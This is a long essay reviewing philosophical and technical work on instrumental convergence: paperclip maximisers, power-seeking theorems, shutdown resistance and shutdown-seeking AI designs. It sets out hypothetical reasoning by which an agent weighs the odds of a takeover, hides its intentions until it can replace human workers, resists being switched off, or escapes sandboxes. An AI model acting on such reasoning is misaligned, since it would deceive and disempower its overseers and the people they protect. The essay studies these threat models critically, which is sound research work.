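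This version of the argument is easier to believe because it doesn't require a single-minded agent, though it does require at least one goal that the agent can never fully satisfy. It is also less obvious that such an agent would give no weight to people. With a million preferences, a few might well concern us, and the agent would give up very little by sparing the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a preference concerning people need not be a preference for our welfare. For example, a machine that liked human conversation might prefer to simulate it.

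The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts more of the blame on the people who choose the goal. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food and family did too. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell's more technical version, which is that a system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a factory's goal might count only paperclips per day, although its managers also decide how much water to take from the river. If every extra litre raises output slightly, the best plan is to take all the water, whereas the river is safe if water makes no difference to output. So the danger arises when the goal leaves out something people value and the agent can sacrifice it to better achieve the goal.

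An intelligent machine could understand what we meant by a request without caring about the reason for it, as Häggström and Dung argue. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, makes a similar point in an interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He says that a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would realise that we wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live in a better world. Hinton thinks this understanding might make us safer if the AI's main concern were our well-being, but he thinks its main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal it has been given.

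According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said in an October 2026 interview that fixed goals worked well enough for laboratory robots that could only drive to the lift or greet a visitor, because people could foresee nearly everything they might do. Fixed goals become a problem when a system can do many more things in the real world.

### Would a more modest goal be safe?

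An obvious safeguard is to ask for a fixed number of paperclips. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32. Once it has made them, it could keep checking that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and acquire more resources for further checks. Each check would add less to its confidence than the one before, but a maximiser would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. It would eventually stop if checking had any real downside.

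*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a related problem. An AI has the goal of keeping the number of widgets, v, at 15, and its utility is −(v − 15)². Random events disturb production, so the expected utility of a plan is:

EU(plan) = −Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²

E(v) is the average number of widgets under the plan, and the variance, Var(v), measures how widely the results spread around that average. A well-run factory can make the last term zero. To reduce the variance as well, the AI might build spare capacity, take over its suppliers and remove anyone who could interfere.

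Whether an AI with a quota should try to take over the world depends on its chance of success. Suppose its quota is 15 widgets and it is penalised by the square of the amount it misses by. Suppose also that an ordinary factory averages 15 widgets with a variance of 4, that a takeover would cut the variance to nearly zero, and that after a failed attempt people would switch the AI off before it made any widgets. The factory then scores −4 on average, a successful takeover about 0, and a failed one −225, so the AI should attempt a takeover only if the chance of failure is below 4/225, or about 1.8%. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible should accept far worse odds. In the post's example, dominating the widget industry yields 10,000 widgets and taking over the world yields 10^60, so if failure yields nothing, a maximiser should attempt the takeover whenever its chance of success is above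 1 in 10^56. A quota would therefore restrain an agent that had a serious chance of losing, but would do much less to restrain one that was almost sure to win.

We could instead build an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95% chance of producing 32 paperclips. It would stop checking once it was confident enough. But a plan to take over the world might also meet the 95% threshold, and the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer an ordinary factory. It would choose whichever acceptable plan it found first. If its makers were about to switch it off before it finished, its chance of success would fall below 95%, so it would have a reason to resist.

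A deadline limits how much the agent can do. An agent that cares only about paperclips made by Friday has no reason to survive past Friday or to send probes to other stars, and it may not be able to conquer anything in a week. But a deadline offers less protection as the agent becomes faster, and it gives the agent no reason to be careful about what it leaves behind.

Making the agent value later paperclips less is a weaker safeguard than giving it a deadline. Suppose a probe launched in a century uses one unit of resources and soon returns two. If the agent values everything a century away at 1% of its present value, those amounts become 0.01 and 0.02, so the launch is still worthwhile. Bostrom uses this reasoning to show that steady discounting need not end an expansion already under way. It may still prevent one from starting, since a very impatient agent would not put resources into technology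 whose benefits are decades away.

A penalty for side effects is the only one of these repairs that gives the agent a reason to care about something besides paperclips, but it is hard to decide which side effects to penalise. If designers list the harms to avoid, the agent remains indifferent to any they forget. If they penalise every change to the world, the agent may do almost nothing useful, and it might even try to stop people from making changes themselves. The penalty must also be large enough, since a fixed penalty of a trillion paperclips would not deter an agent that expected to make 10^55 of them.

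Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposes giving up the fixed goal. His machine would try to satisfy human preferences while being uncertain what they are, and would learn about them from what people say and do. If someone reached for the off switch, the machine would have evidence that its plan was bad and could have a reason to let them press it. It would also tend to leave things alone when it did not know their value to people. This addresses the Midas problem more directly than a quota does. Russell admits that much remains unsolved. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine might learn to change them in ways that made them easier to satisfy.

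### Would the maximiser need us?

A paperclip maximiser that killed everyone tomorrow might soon stop making paperclips, because nobody would be left to maintain its hardware. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected this problem. An AI's processors, memory chips, cooling pumps and fans all wear out, and people around the world make and replace them. Neyer worked on data-centre reliability at Google, where getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably proved very hard. Humans, by contrast, run on about 90 watts, heal themselves and produce their own replacements. An AI that doesn't fully understand what it depends on might therefore treat people very gently, to avoid destroying itself by accident.

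This gives a maximiser a good reason to wait. Suppose it could make paperclips for a billion years and needed 20 years to build its own mines, power stations and chip factories. Those 20 years would be 0.000002% of its time, so waiting would be worthwhile if it improved the maximiser's chance of surviving by even one in a million. In the meantime, the maximiser would have a strong reason to keep the economy running, and people might find it pleasant to do business with.

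In the comments on Neyer's essay, Richard Ngo replied that this counts against an AI suddenly killing humans, but not against it gradually replacing them with automation. Neyer largely accepted the point and wrote that the discussion could now turn to an AI that keeps people alive until it has replaced them. Ngo also noted that many rulers who needed cheap labour enslaved people instead of treating them gently. An AI that depends on human workers has a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but not a reason to respect their freedom.

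A paperclip maximiser has reason to cooperate with people until it can replace everything essential they supply. If it had excellent mining robots but no way to make chips, it would still need us once its spare chips ran out. After it could replace us, trade with people might still bring it some paperclips, but it would use our land and energy itself if that produced more, unless people could bargain for something better. Arbital compares this to buying a plane ticket. A $20,000 ticket will get you to San Francisco, but you won't buy it if someone else sells one for $400. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that calculates digits of pi, which might cooperate with us until it expected to produce more digits by turning on us.

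Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an agent to hide its intentions while it still needs people. It might hire workers for small tasks that raised no suspicion, none of whom knew about the others, until it controlled its own supply chains. But they think the threat of shutdown or of a rival AI might force it to act early. The agent could then rationally attack before it could maintain itself, if waiting looked even worse.

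Neyer suggested watching for a sealed data centre whose machines do all the repairs and which needs only discarded electronics from outside. In 2022 he thought we were far from building one. Such a data centre would be a useful warning sign, but a maximiser trying to avoid suspicion would have good reason to build it in secret, or to let people build it for their own purposes.

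## Do most goals give an agent reason to seek power?

Most of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, such as survival and resources, are ways to keep or gain power, roughly the ability to influence what happens in the world. Some researchers therefore argue that power is useful for nearly any final goal, and that capable agents will tend to seek it. If they are right, a very capable agent could be dangerous even if we knew nothing about its goal. Mathematicians and philosophers have tried to prove this argument, but they have proved less of it than its supporters hoped.

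### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Bostrom reasons that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that it doesn't follow from something being useful to an agent that the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and what else the agent could be doing.

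Suppose an agent expects to achieve 40 units of its goal by carrying on as it is. If it controlled the world economy, it would achieve 100, and if it tried to take control and failed, it would achieve nothing. Power would be worth an extra 60 units to this agent, but trying to get it would be rational only if the chance of success were above 0.4.

Some people argue that a superintelligence could acquire power with few downsides. Gallow replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who expects few of them is already assuming something about the agent's goals. This is a good reply about downsides such as lost time or broken promises, but a weaker one about the chance of success, because greater skill can raise that chance whatever the agent wants.

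The philosopher David Thorstad draws the same distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer do so in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument that power-seeking will lead to existential catastrophe has to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek that kind of control.

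Some misaligned agents clearly would not have reason to seek power. Thorstad imagines a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. To threaten humanity, an agent would need a much worse fault. It might give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or have some other goal that could become valuable enough to outweigh that loss. The paperclip maximiser has both faults. The theorems about power are meant to show, without examining any particular goal, that many agents would behave as it does.

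### Counting outcomes

In the simplest version of the mathematical argument, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among n others. If we assign values to the outcomes at random, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prefers shutdown with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is 25% when n is 3 and 1% when n is 99.

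Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), which Thorstad restates. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Rewards count for less the later they come, at a rate set by a number γ between 0 and 1. They define the power an agent has in a state s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

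V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent collects from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer influence it. E averages over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. With 99 states to choose from, its power is 0.99.

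Turner and colleagues claim that their results hold for "most" reward functions, in a special sense. A result holds for most reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of arranging them among the states favour the result as favour the reverse. For example, if shutting down, making tea and making coffee have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six arrangements. Shutting down is best in two of them, and staying on to make tea or coffee is best in the other four.

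They then prove that a state with more options has at least as much power, in this sense, as a state with fewer. One state has more options than another if the futures open to the agent from it include a copy of those open from the other, after swapping the labels of some states. They also compare two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment, which the agent cannot reach in any other way. They prove that if the first part contains a copy of the second, then for most reward functions the first action is at least as likely to be optimal.

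An agent that is shut down can't reach any other state, so shutdown usually ranks low in such comparisons. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

### Sheep, robbers and rearranged values

Thorstad objects that these theorems do not support the conjecture. As Turner and colleagues define power, an agent has more of it when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whether it wants to save the whales or rule the world. Resisting shutdown is also different from wanting to disempower humanity. It makes a harmful agent harder to stop, but doesn't explain why the agent would be harmful. This seems right, although the result about shutdown would still be a problem for developers, who may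 need to shut an agent down to correct a goal that has turned out wrong.

His next objection is that even if the theorems did show a danger, it would be easy to remove. We could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the outside world has three, a random agent that can settle in whichever state it likes best will choose Dreamland 97% of the time. So the same reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown should lead us to expect them to enter Dreamland.

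One possible reply is that a sophisticated agent would treat the states in Dreamland as one because they are all much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that accepting it means giving up on counting states as a way to predict behaviour. A defender could say that outcomes in the outside world differ in ways that goals are usually about, such as the number of paperclips, whereas imaginary sheep are all much alike. That is a reasonable assumption about most goals that people would give a machine, but the theorems were supposed to work without any assumption about what agents want.

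The last objection concerns the rearranged values. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them rank a crime highest. This doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. An AI system's goals likewise come from its training, so the number of bad goals it could conceivably have had tells us little about how likely training is to produce one.

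Training sometimes produces the wrong goal. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. That is weak evidence, since a system can know what people want without caring about it, and what a model says it would do may differ from what it does. But his objection to the theorems doesn't depend on this evidence, because they don't show how often training goes badly wrong. Only evidence about training could settle that.

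### What would an agent with random goals do?

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's goals are random. His model assigns a value to every way the world could turn out. He assumes that every outcome has the same average value, that values above and below that average are equally likely, and that the values of different outcomes are independent. He also assumes that no two acts lead to the same outcome, because an agent might care about which act it performed.

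In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, and averages tend to fall near the middle, so an act with a single certain outcome is more likely to be the best (or the worst). If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of:

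σ × √(Σ P(outcome given act)²)

If each outcome's utility is drawn independently with standard deviation σ, an act's expected utility has a standard deviation of σ when the act has one certain outcome and σ/2 when it has four equally likely ones. The effect on the agent's choices can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

Agents with randomly chosen goals also tend to favour acts that leave them more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day, and the agent can either take that day's prize and stop or wait for the next one. With ten prizes, the agent prefers the first to all the others only one time in ten, so it usually waits. Taking the first prize ends the agent's choices, as shutdown does in the earlier example.

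The third bias is towards keeping one's goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its present goals and later choose between a and b, or adopt new goals that will certainly lead it to choose a. Keeping its goals lets it choose the better of two outcomes instead of getting only one. If the values of the three outcomes (a or b with its present goals, and a with new ones) are independent and follow the same distribution, it will keep its goals two times out of three.

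That confirms one item on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias towards the other four, which are survival, self-improvement, better technology and more resources. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so a random agent that settles on a complete plan at the start will probably play. The example is rather artificial, because staying alive usually gives an agent more choices and here it gives fewer. But it shows that preferring to have choices is different from preferring to survive.

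All these biases make some actions more likely than others, but not necessarily likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, a random agent might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity.

In an online discussion of a draft of Gallow's paper, one reader suggested that the biases he had found already favoured getting rid of other agents, because the world would be more predictable without them. Gallow answered that a plan to eliminate humanity might leave a great deal to chance, even if the world became orderly afterwards, because it would depend on people's responses, which are hard to predict. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.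 These are good reasons to doubt that the biases favour extinction, but they don't show that the biases work against it.

Another participant in the discussion made a stronger criticism. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the best plans may start in the same way, for example by improving technology. The critic imagined a world described by 1,000 numbers. An agent can change them by 0.01 at a time, or by 0.1 at a time once it has spent a move on technology. If it has 1,000 moves and wants one of the numbers to be as high as possible, it can raise that number by 10 with small changes alone, or by 99.9 if it spends its first move on technology.

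Gallow replied that he did not know which of the biases he described would be stronger in a case like this. The answer depends largely on his assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. If they are, a world in which the number has gone up by 99.9 is no more likely to be the best than one in which it has gone up by 10, and being able to go further is no advantage in itself. Other readers found the assumption unrealistic because agents tend to value similar worlds similarly, and they seem right. An agent that likes paperclips will usually slightly prefer a world with slightly more of them, so it has a use for technology that Gallow's random agent lacks.

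### When one position is more powerful than another

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and ends in possible outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow gives each outcome some probability. Decision theorists call such a set of probabilities a lottery, and the more lotteries an agent can bring about, the more powerful its position.

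Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility and is not indifferent among all outcomes. He assumes that every assignment of values is possible and that swapping values between outcomes makes an assignment no more or less likely, but he doesn't assume that the values are independent. He then compares several ways in which one position can be more powerful than another:

| What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
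|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | More than half the time |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to shift its probabilities a little in any direction | Almost always |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and others | At least half the time |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, with room to shift their probabilities in any direction | More than half the time |

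The second row is the most striking. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the weaker position, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the other two. In the stronger position, it can raise the probability of any one to 0.9, leaving 0.05 for each of the others. Any agent that prefers some outcome to another will do better in the stronger position. More money, energy or computing power might give an agent this sort of advantage, although Tarsney admits that it takes some idealisation to suppose they help with every goal.

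Such an agent will also run a risk to improve its position. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the weaker position is worth 0.5 to it and the stronger one 0.9, so it should try to move up even if the attempt has a 44% chance of leaving it with an outcome worth 0. An agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and only the third at 0 already expects 0.75 in the weaker position, so it should accept a risk of at most 21%.

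Tarsney thinks that survival usually increases an agent's power. An agent that survives could do nothing, and things would then turn out much as they would have if it had died, so survival leaves open every outcome that death does and usually more. Free information is similar, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Gallow would count dying and surviving without acting as different outcomes, since an agent might care which happened. His approach makes sense for an agent that hates existing. Tarsney's is more natural for an agent that cares only about paperclips, because the number of paperclips is the same whether it dies or survives and does nothing.

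In most real choices, each option offers some possibilities that the other doesn't. Tarsney proves that no score for power can rank every position so that randomly chosen agents tend to choose the higher-scoring one. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. In position A, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

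An agent that finds nine of the outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers A (worth 1 to it) to B (worth 11/12). An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless prefers B (worth 1/4) to A (worth 1/9). Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easy to please, like the first, or hard to please, like the second. If we know nothing about that, we can't work out the more likely choice from any measure of power.

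The problem does not arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be worth more to an agent that maximises expected utility. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. He therefore expects the idea of convergence to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of one among many of similar strength. In a world like ours, seeking power is risky and rules out some things an agent may want, such as a quiet private life.

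Even absolute power need not take power away from anyone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, but only because the others would defer. When agents want different things and won't defer, one has the power to get what it wants only if the others can't stop it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself, and so might pass up even a very good opportunity to gain power.

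### How much power is enough?

An agent could have good reason to seek some power but no reason to seek a dangerous amount. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that defenders of instrumental convergence overlook this because they don't ask what the alternative to acquiring vast resources is. Almost any agent will do better by acquiring vast resources than by acquiring none. In the same way, almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, but we should worry about him only if he is likely to face that choice.

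An agent could usually seek moderate resources instead, and for many goals those would be enough. In Sharadin's example, you can buy gum as easily with a dollar as with a million dollars. Someone whose goal is to be middle-class even has reason not to acquire a fortune. Bostrom's examples tend to be open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. Even an agent with an open-ended goal might do better to seek moderate resources, since seeking extreme ones is harder and can fail more disastrously.

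This is convincing as a claim about all possible goals, but less reassuring about the goals people might actually give an agent. A company that wanted higher profits or faster research could nearly always use more resources. The point about difficulty also depends on the agent, since building a vast computing network may be too risky for one and routine for another.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. On this view, acquiring a bigger computer doesn't promote the goal of counting grains of sand, because no more grains have been counted. By the same reasoning, buying a train ticket to Paris doesn't promote the goal of being in Paris. The account is therefore of little use for predicting how a planner will behave, and Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with one based on probability.

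*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents the strongest result in favour of taking everything, using a model with more definite assumptions. The model divides the universe into regions and includes an agent that cares about some of them but not about ours. Some activities in our region produce more resources than they use, as solar panels do when they generate more energy than it took to make them. If the agent could use the surplus to get a better result elsewhere than it could otherwise, then every optimal strategy involves taking resources from our region. The same is true if the agent cares about our region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose here.

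The paper illustrates this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a cell from 0 to 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about our region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all our cells or all but one. If it does care, it turns our cells into 1s or burns them, and leaves at most one 0. We probably wouldn't like either outcome unless we also wanted 1s.

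Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave us alone because space has plenty of resources. The agent doesn't have to choose between space and the Earth if it gains from exploiting both. Like Bostrom's pi calculator, it would trade with us, as others expect, only as long as it gained more by trading than by taking what it wants. These answers follow from the model's assumptions, which include a nearly omniscient agent and a toy universe with nobody who could fight back. They also depend on the agent having so much left to do. If every cell it cared about were already a 1, it would have no reason to burn ours.

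### More rationality or more opportunity?

Most goals probably give an agent a reason to want more power if it can get it without giving anything up. Far fewer make it rational to seize power from everyone else. That is usually rational only if, as the paperclip argument assumes, the agent has an open-ended goal, little concern for the people in the way and a good chance of success. The theorems don't establish how many future AI systems will have goals like that.

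They also don't show that becoming more rational makes an agent seek power, because every agent in them is already perfectly rational. Greater rationality makes an agent's behaviour depend more closely on its goal and its real chances of success. For the agent that should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40%, good judgement means holding back at 10% and making the attempt at 70%, when a worse reasoner might miss the opportunity.

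Becoming more rational could therefore make a badly placed agent safer if its opportunities stay the same, but an agent with this goal becomes more dangerous as its opportunities grow. In practice, rationality and opportunity are hard to separate, because skills such as planning and predicting how people will react help an agent both judge its chances and improve them. But an agent that becomes twice as good at planning gains little opportunity if the people and machines that could stop it improve just as much.

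## When would a rational agent destroy itself or ruin its own goal?

An agent that seeks power will usually also try to survive. But unless it values survival for its own sake, it has no reason to survive when its destruction would serve its goal better. An agent that wants to survive can still destroy itself if it misunderstands what it is made of, or if it keeps accepting bets that each look worthwhile.

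### When death scores higher than life

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines when an ideal reward-maximiser like AIXI would choose to die. At each step, AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. The probabilities it assigns to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent assigns a 3% probability to dying at that step.

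They prove that such an agent treats death exactly like a state it can never leave that gives a reward of 0 forever. This value follows from how the agent calculates, so nobody has to choose it. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.6 a day for the next ten days. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so it takes the first chance to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't normally change what an agent does, because all its options become worse by the same amount, but here the value of death stays at 0.

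Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about when an agent that knows its environment from the start would choose certain death. The agent never does so if its rewards are never negative and it has a better option, but does so whenever it can if its rewards are all negative. The proofs do not cover actions that risk death without making it certain, or AIXI itself, which has to learn about its environment.

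An agent that destroys itself to receive a reward of 0 instead of −4 acts rationally. But a negative reward is only a number, so an agent that feels nothing does not escape suffering by dying.

### Agents that want to be switched off

Martin and colleagues suggest that a preference for death could work as a "tripwire". An agent with this preference would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself until it was superintelligent. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop a similar idea into a design for useful AI systems. The system's only final goal is to be shut down, but its designers put obstacles in the way and remove them once it has done some work. For example, they could lock the off button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe in exchange for completed tasks. A system that learns to hack will open the safe itself instead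 of doing the tasks, and will switch itself off before using that skill on anything else.

Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is much easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as the system's use of computing power falling below some threshold, and reward the system in training whenever it presses an off button. A shutdown goal also avoids most of the trouble with Bostrom's agent, which made 32 paperclips and then kept checking them. A system that has shut down can't keep checking, and it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because it has to exist to believe anything.

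*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving a system a second goal, being helpful, to pursue if it fails to shut itself down. The system would run inside two nested "sandboxes" that limit what it can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has the off button just outside it. Any ability that worries the designers should also give the system an easy way to shut itself down. For example, if they fear that it will gain free access to the web, they can give it the address of a web page that shuts it down as soon as anyone visits.

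Conitzer also sets out the conditions under which this would guarantee safety. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must build and test a system whose abilities fall between the two before they build the dangerous one. That system must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The requirement that developers stop may be the hardest to meet, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a reason to make the button harder to reach.

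An agent that wants only to be off could also be dangerous. Conitzer points out that it might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or build other powerful AI systems to make sure it was really gone. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that regards all its copies as parts of itself and tries to destroy the world to get rid of them. A weaker system might behave as badly as it could until frightened people turned it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people could shut it down slowly, leaving it too little computing power to cause trouble while delaying the shutdown it wants. This would work only while people had enough control to impose it.

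Training might also produce the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, so it stays on to keep taking them.

These proposals replace an open-ended goal with one the agent can finish, which removes much of its reason to gather resources. They do not make it care about people. Even a clean shutdown could be disastrous if people had depended on the agent for years before it managed to shut itself down.

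### Must other agents resist shutdown?

Most writers on AI risk worry that an agent will refuse to be turned off, not that it will destroy itself. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try either to prevent or to cause the pressing of an off button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines one of these theorems, in which an agent can protect the button from being pressed, press it or leave it alone. The agent acts to bring about whichever result it expects to be better. If it expects 6 from living and 0 from dying, it protects the button, but if it expects −4 from living, it presses it. Only an agent that valued both results equally would have no reason to interfere.

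Thorstad objects that in the theorem's setup, nobody asks the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something foul it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to carry on until someone warns it that doing so will cause a catastrophe. As in Russell's proposal, the warning is evidence against the agent's plan, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to stop. An existential catastrophe would also badly set back many goals an agent might have.

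Thorstad replies similarly to Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might well steal an albino snake because it had never met one. Present AI systems generalise much better than that, though not perfectly.

Thorstad is right that these theorems do not show that future agents would ignore a desperate request to stop. But his reply also depends on what the agent wants. A paperclip maximiser told that its plan will kill everyone would care only that people may be about to interfere. Thorstad accepts that such an agent would not comply, and asks for evidence that we are likely to build one.

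The answer matters in practice because making agents indifferent to shutdown can make them less useful. Thorstad discusses agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In one of his examples, an agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps. An agent trained this way presses the button only about half the time, even if the longer game offers far more coins. Thorstad thinks this is a large loss of usefulness to accept unless shutdown resistance is a serious danger.

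### Why survival can make an agent overconfident

An agent that wants to live needs to know what could kill it, and AIXI has trouble learning this. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely, one in which every step carries a 10% chance of death and one in which the world is safe but otherwise the same. Each time the agent survives, it should multiply the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 22 steps, the odds are about ten to one in favour of safety, and after 44 steps about a hundred to one. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

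Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of death tends to zero as it goes on surviving, however great the true danger is. The result applies only to the actions AIXI takes. If it always stays away from the edge of a cliff, it can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

AIXI's inference is reasonable, because if the two hypotheses really were equally likely, most agents that survived 44 steps would be in the safe world. But an agent that survived that long in the risky world by luck would be almost sure it was safe, even though its next step still had a 10% chance of killing it. It would then see little point in giving anything up to protect itself. Such extreme overconfidence should be rare, since an agent in the risky world has only about a 1% chance of lasting 44 steps. Milder overconfidence would be common, because more than half of the agents in the risky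 world survive the first six steps, by which time they think the safe world is nearly twice as likely as the risky one.

### The anvil problem

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI will at some point "drop an anvil" on its own head "just to see what happens" (quoted in Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*). The worlds AIXI considers are those that a computer program could generate. No program can compute AIXI itself, so none of these worlds contains AIXI as a physical object that an anvil could crush.

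*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is running their brain. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such a player, Alexei, with Emmy, who, like any real agent, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the entire game in his mind and never needs to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else in it.

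AIXI can expect its observations to stop, which is how Martin and colleagues define death. But in a discussion of his essay *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that this is more like predicting the end of everything than picturing the world going on without it. AIXI can consider the possibility that dropping an anvil is the last thing it will ever do, but it cannot infer this from the facts that anvils crush computers and that it runs on one.

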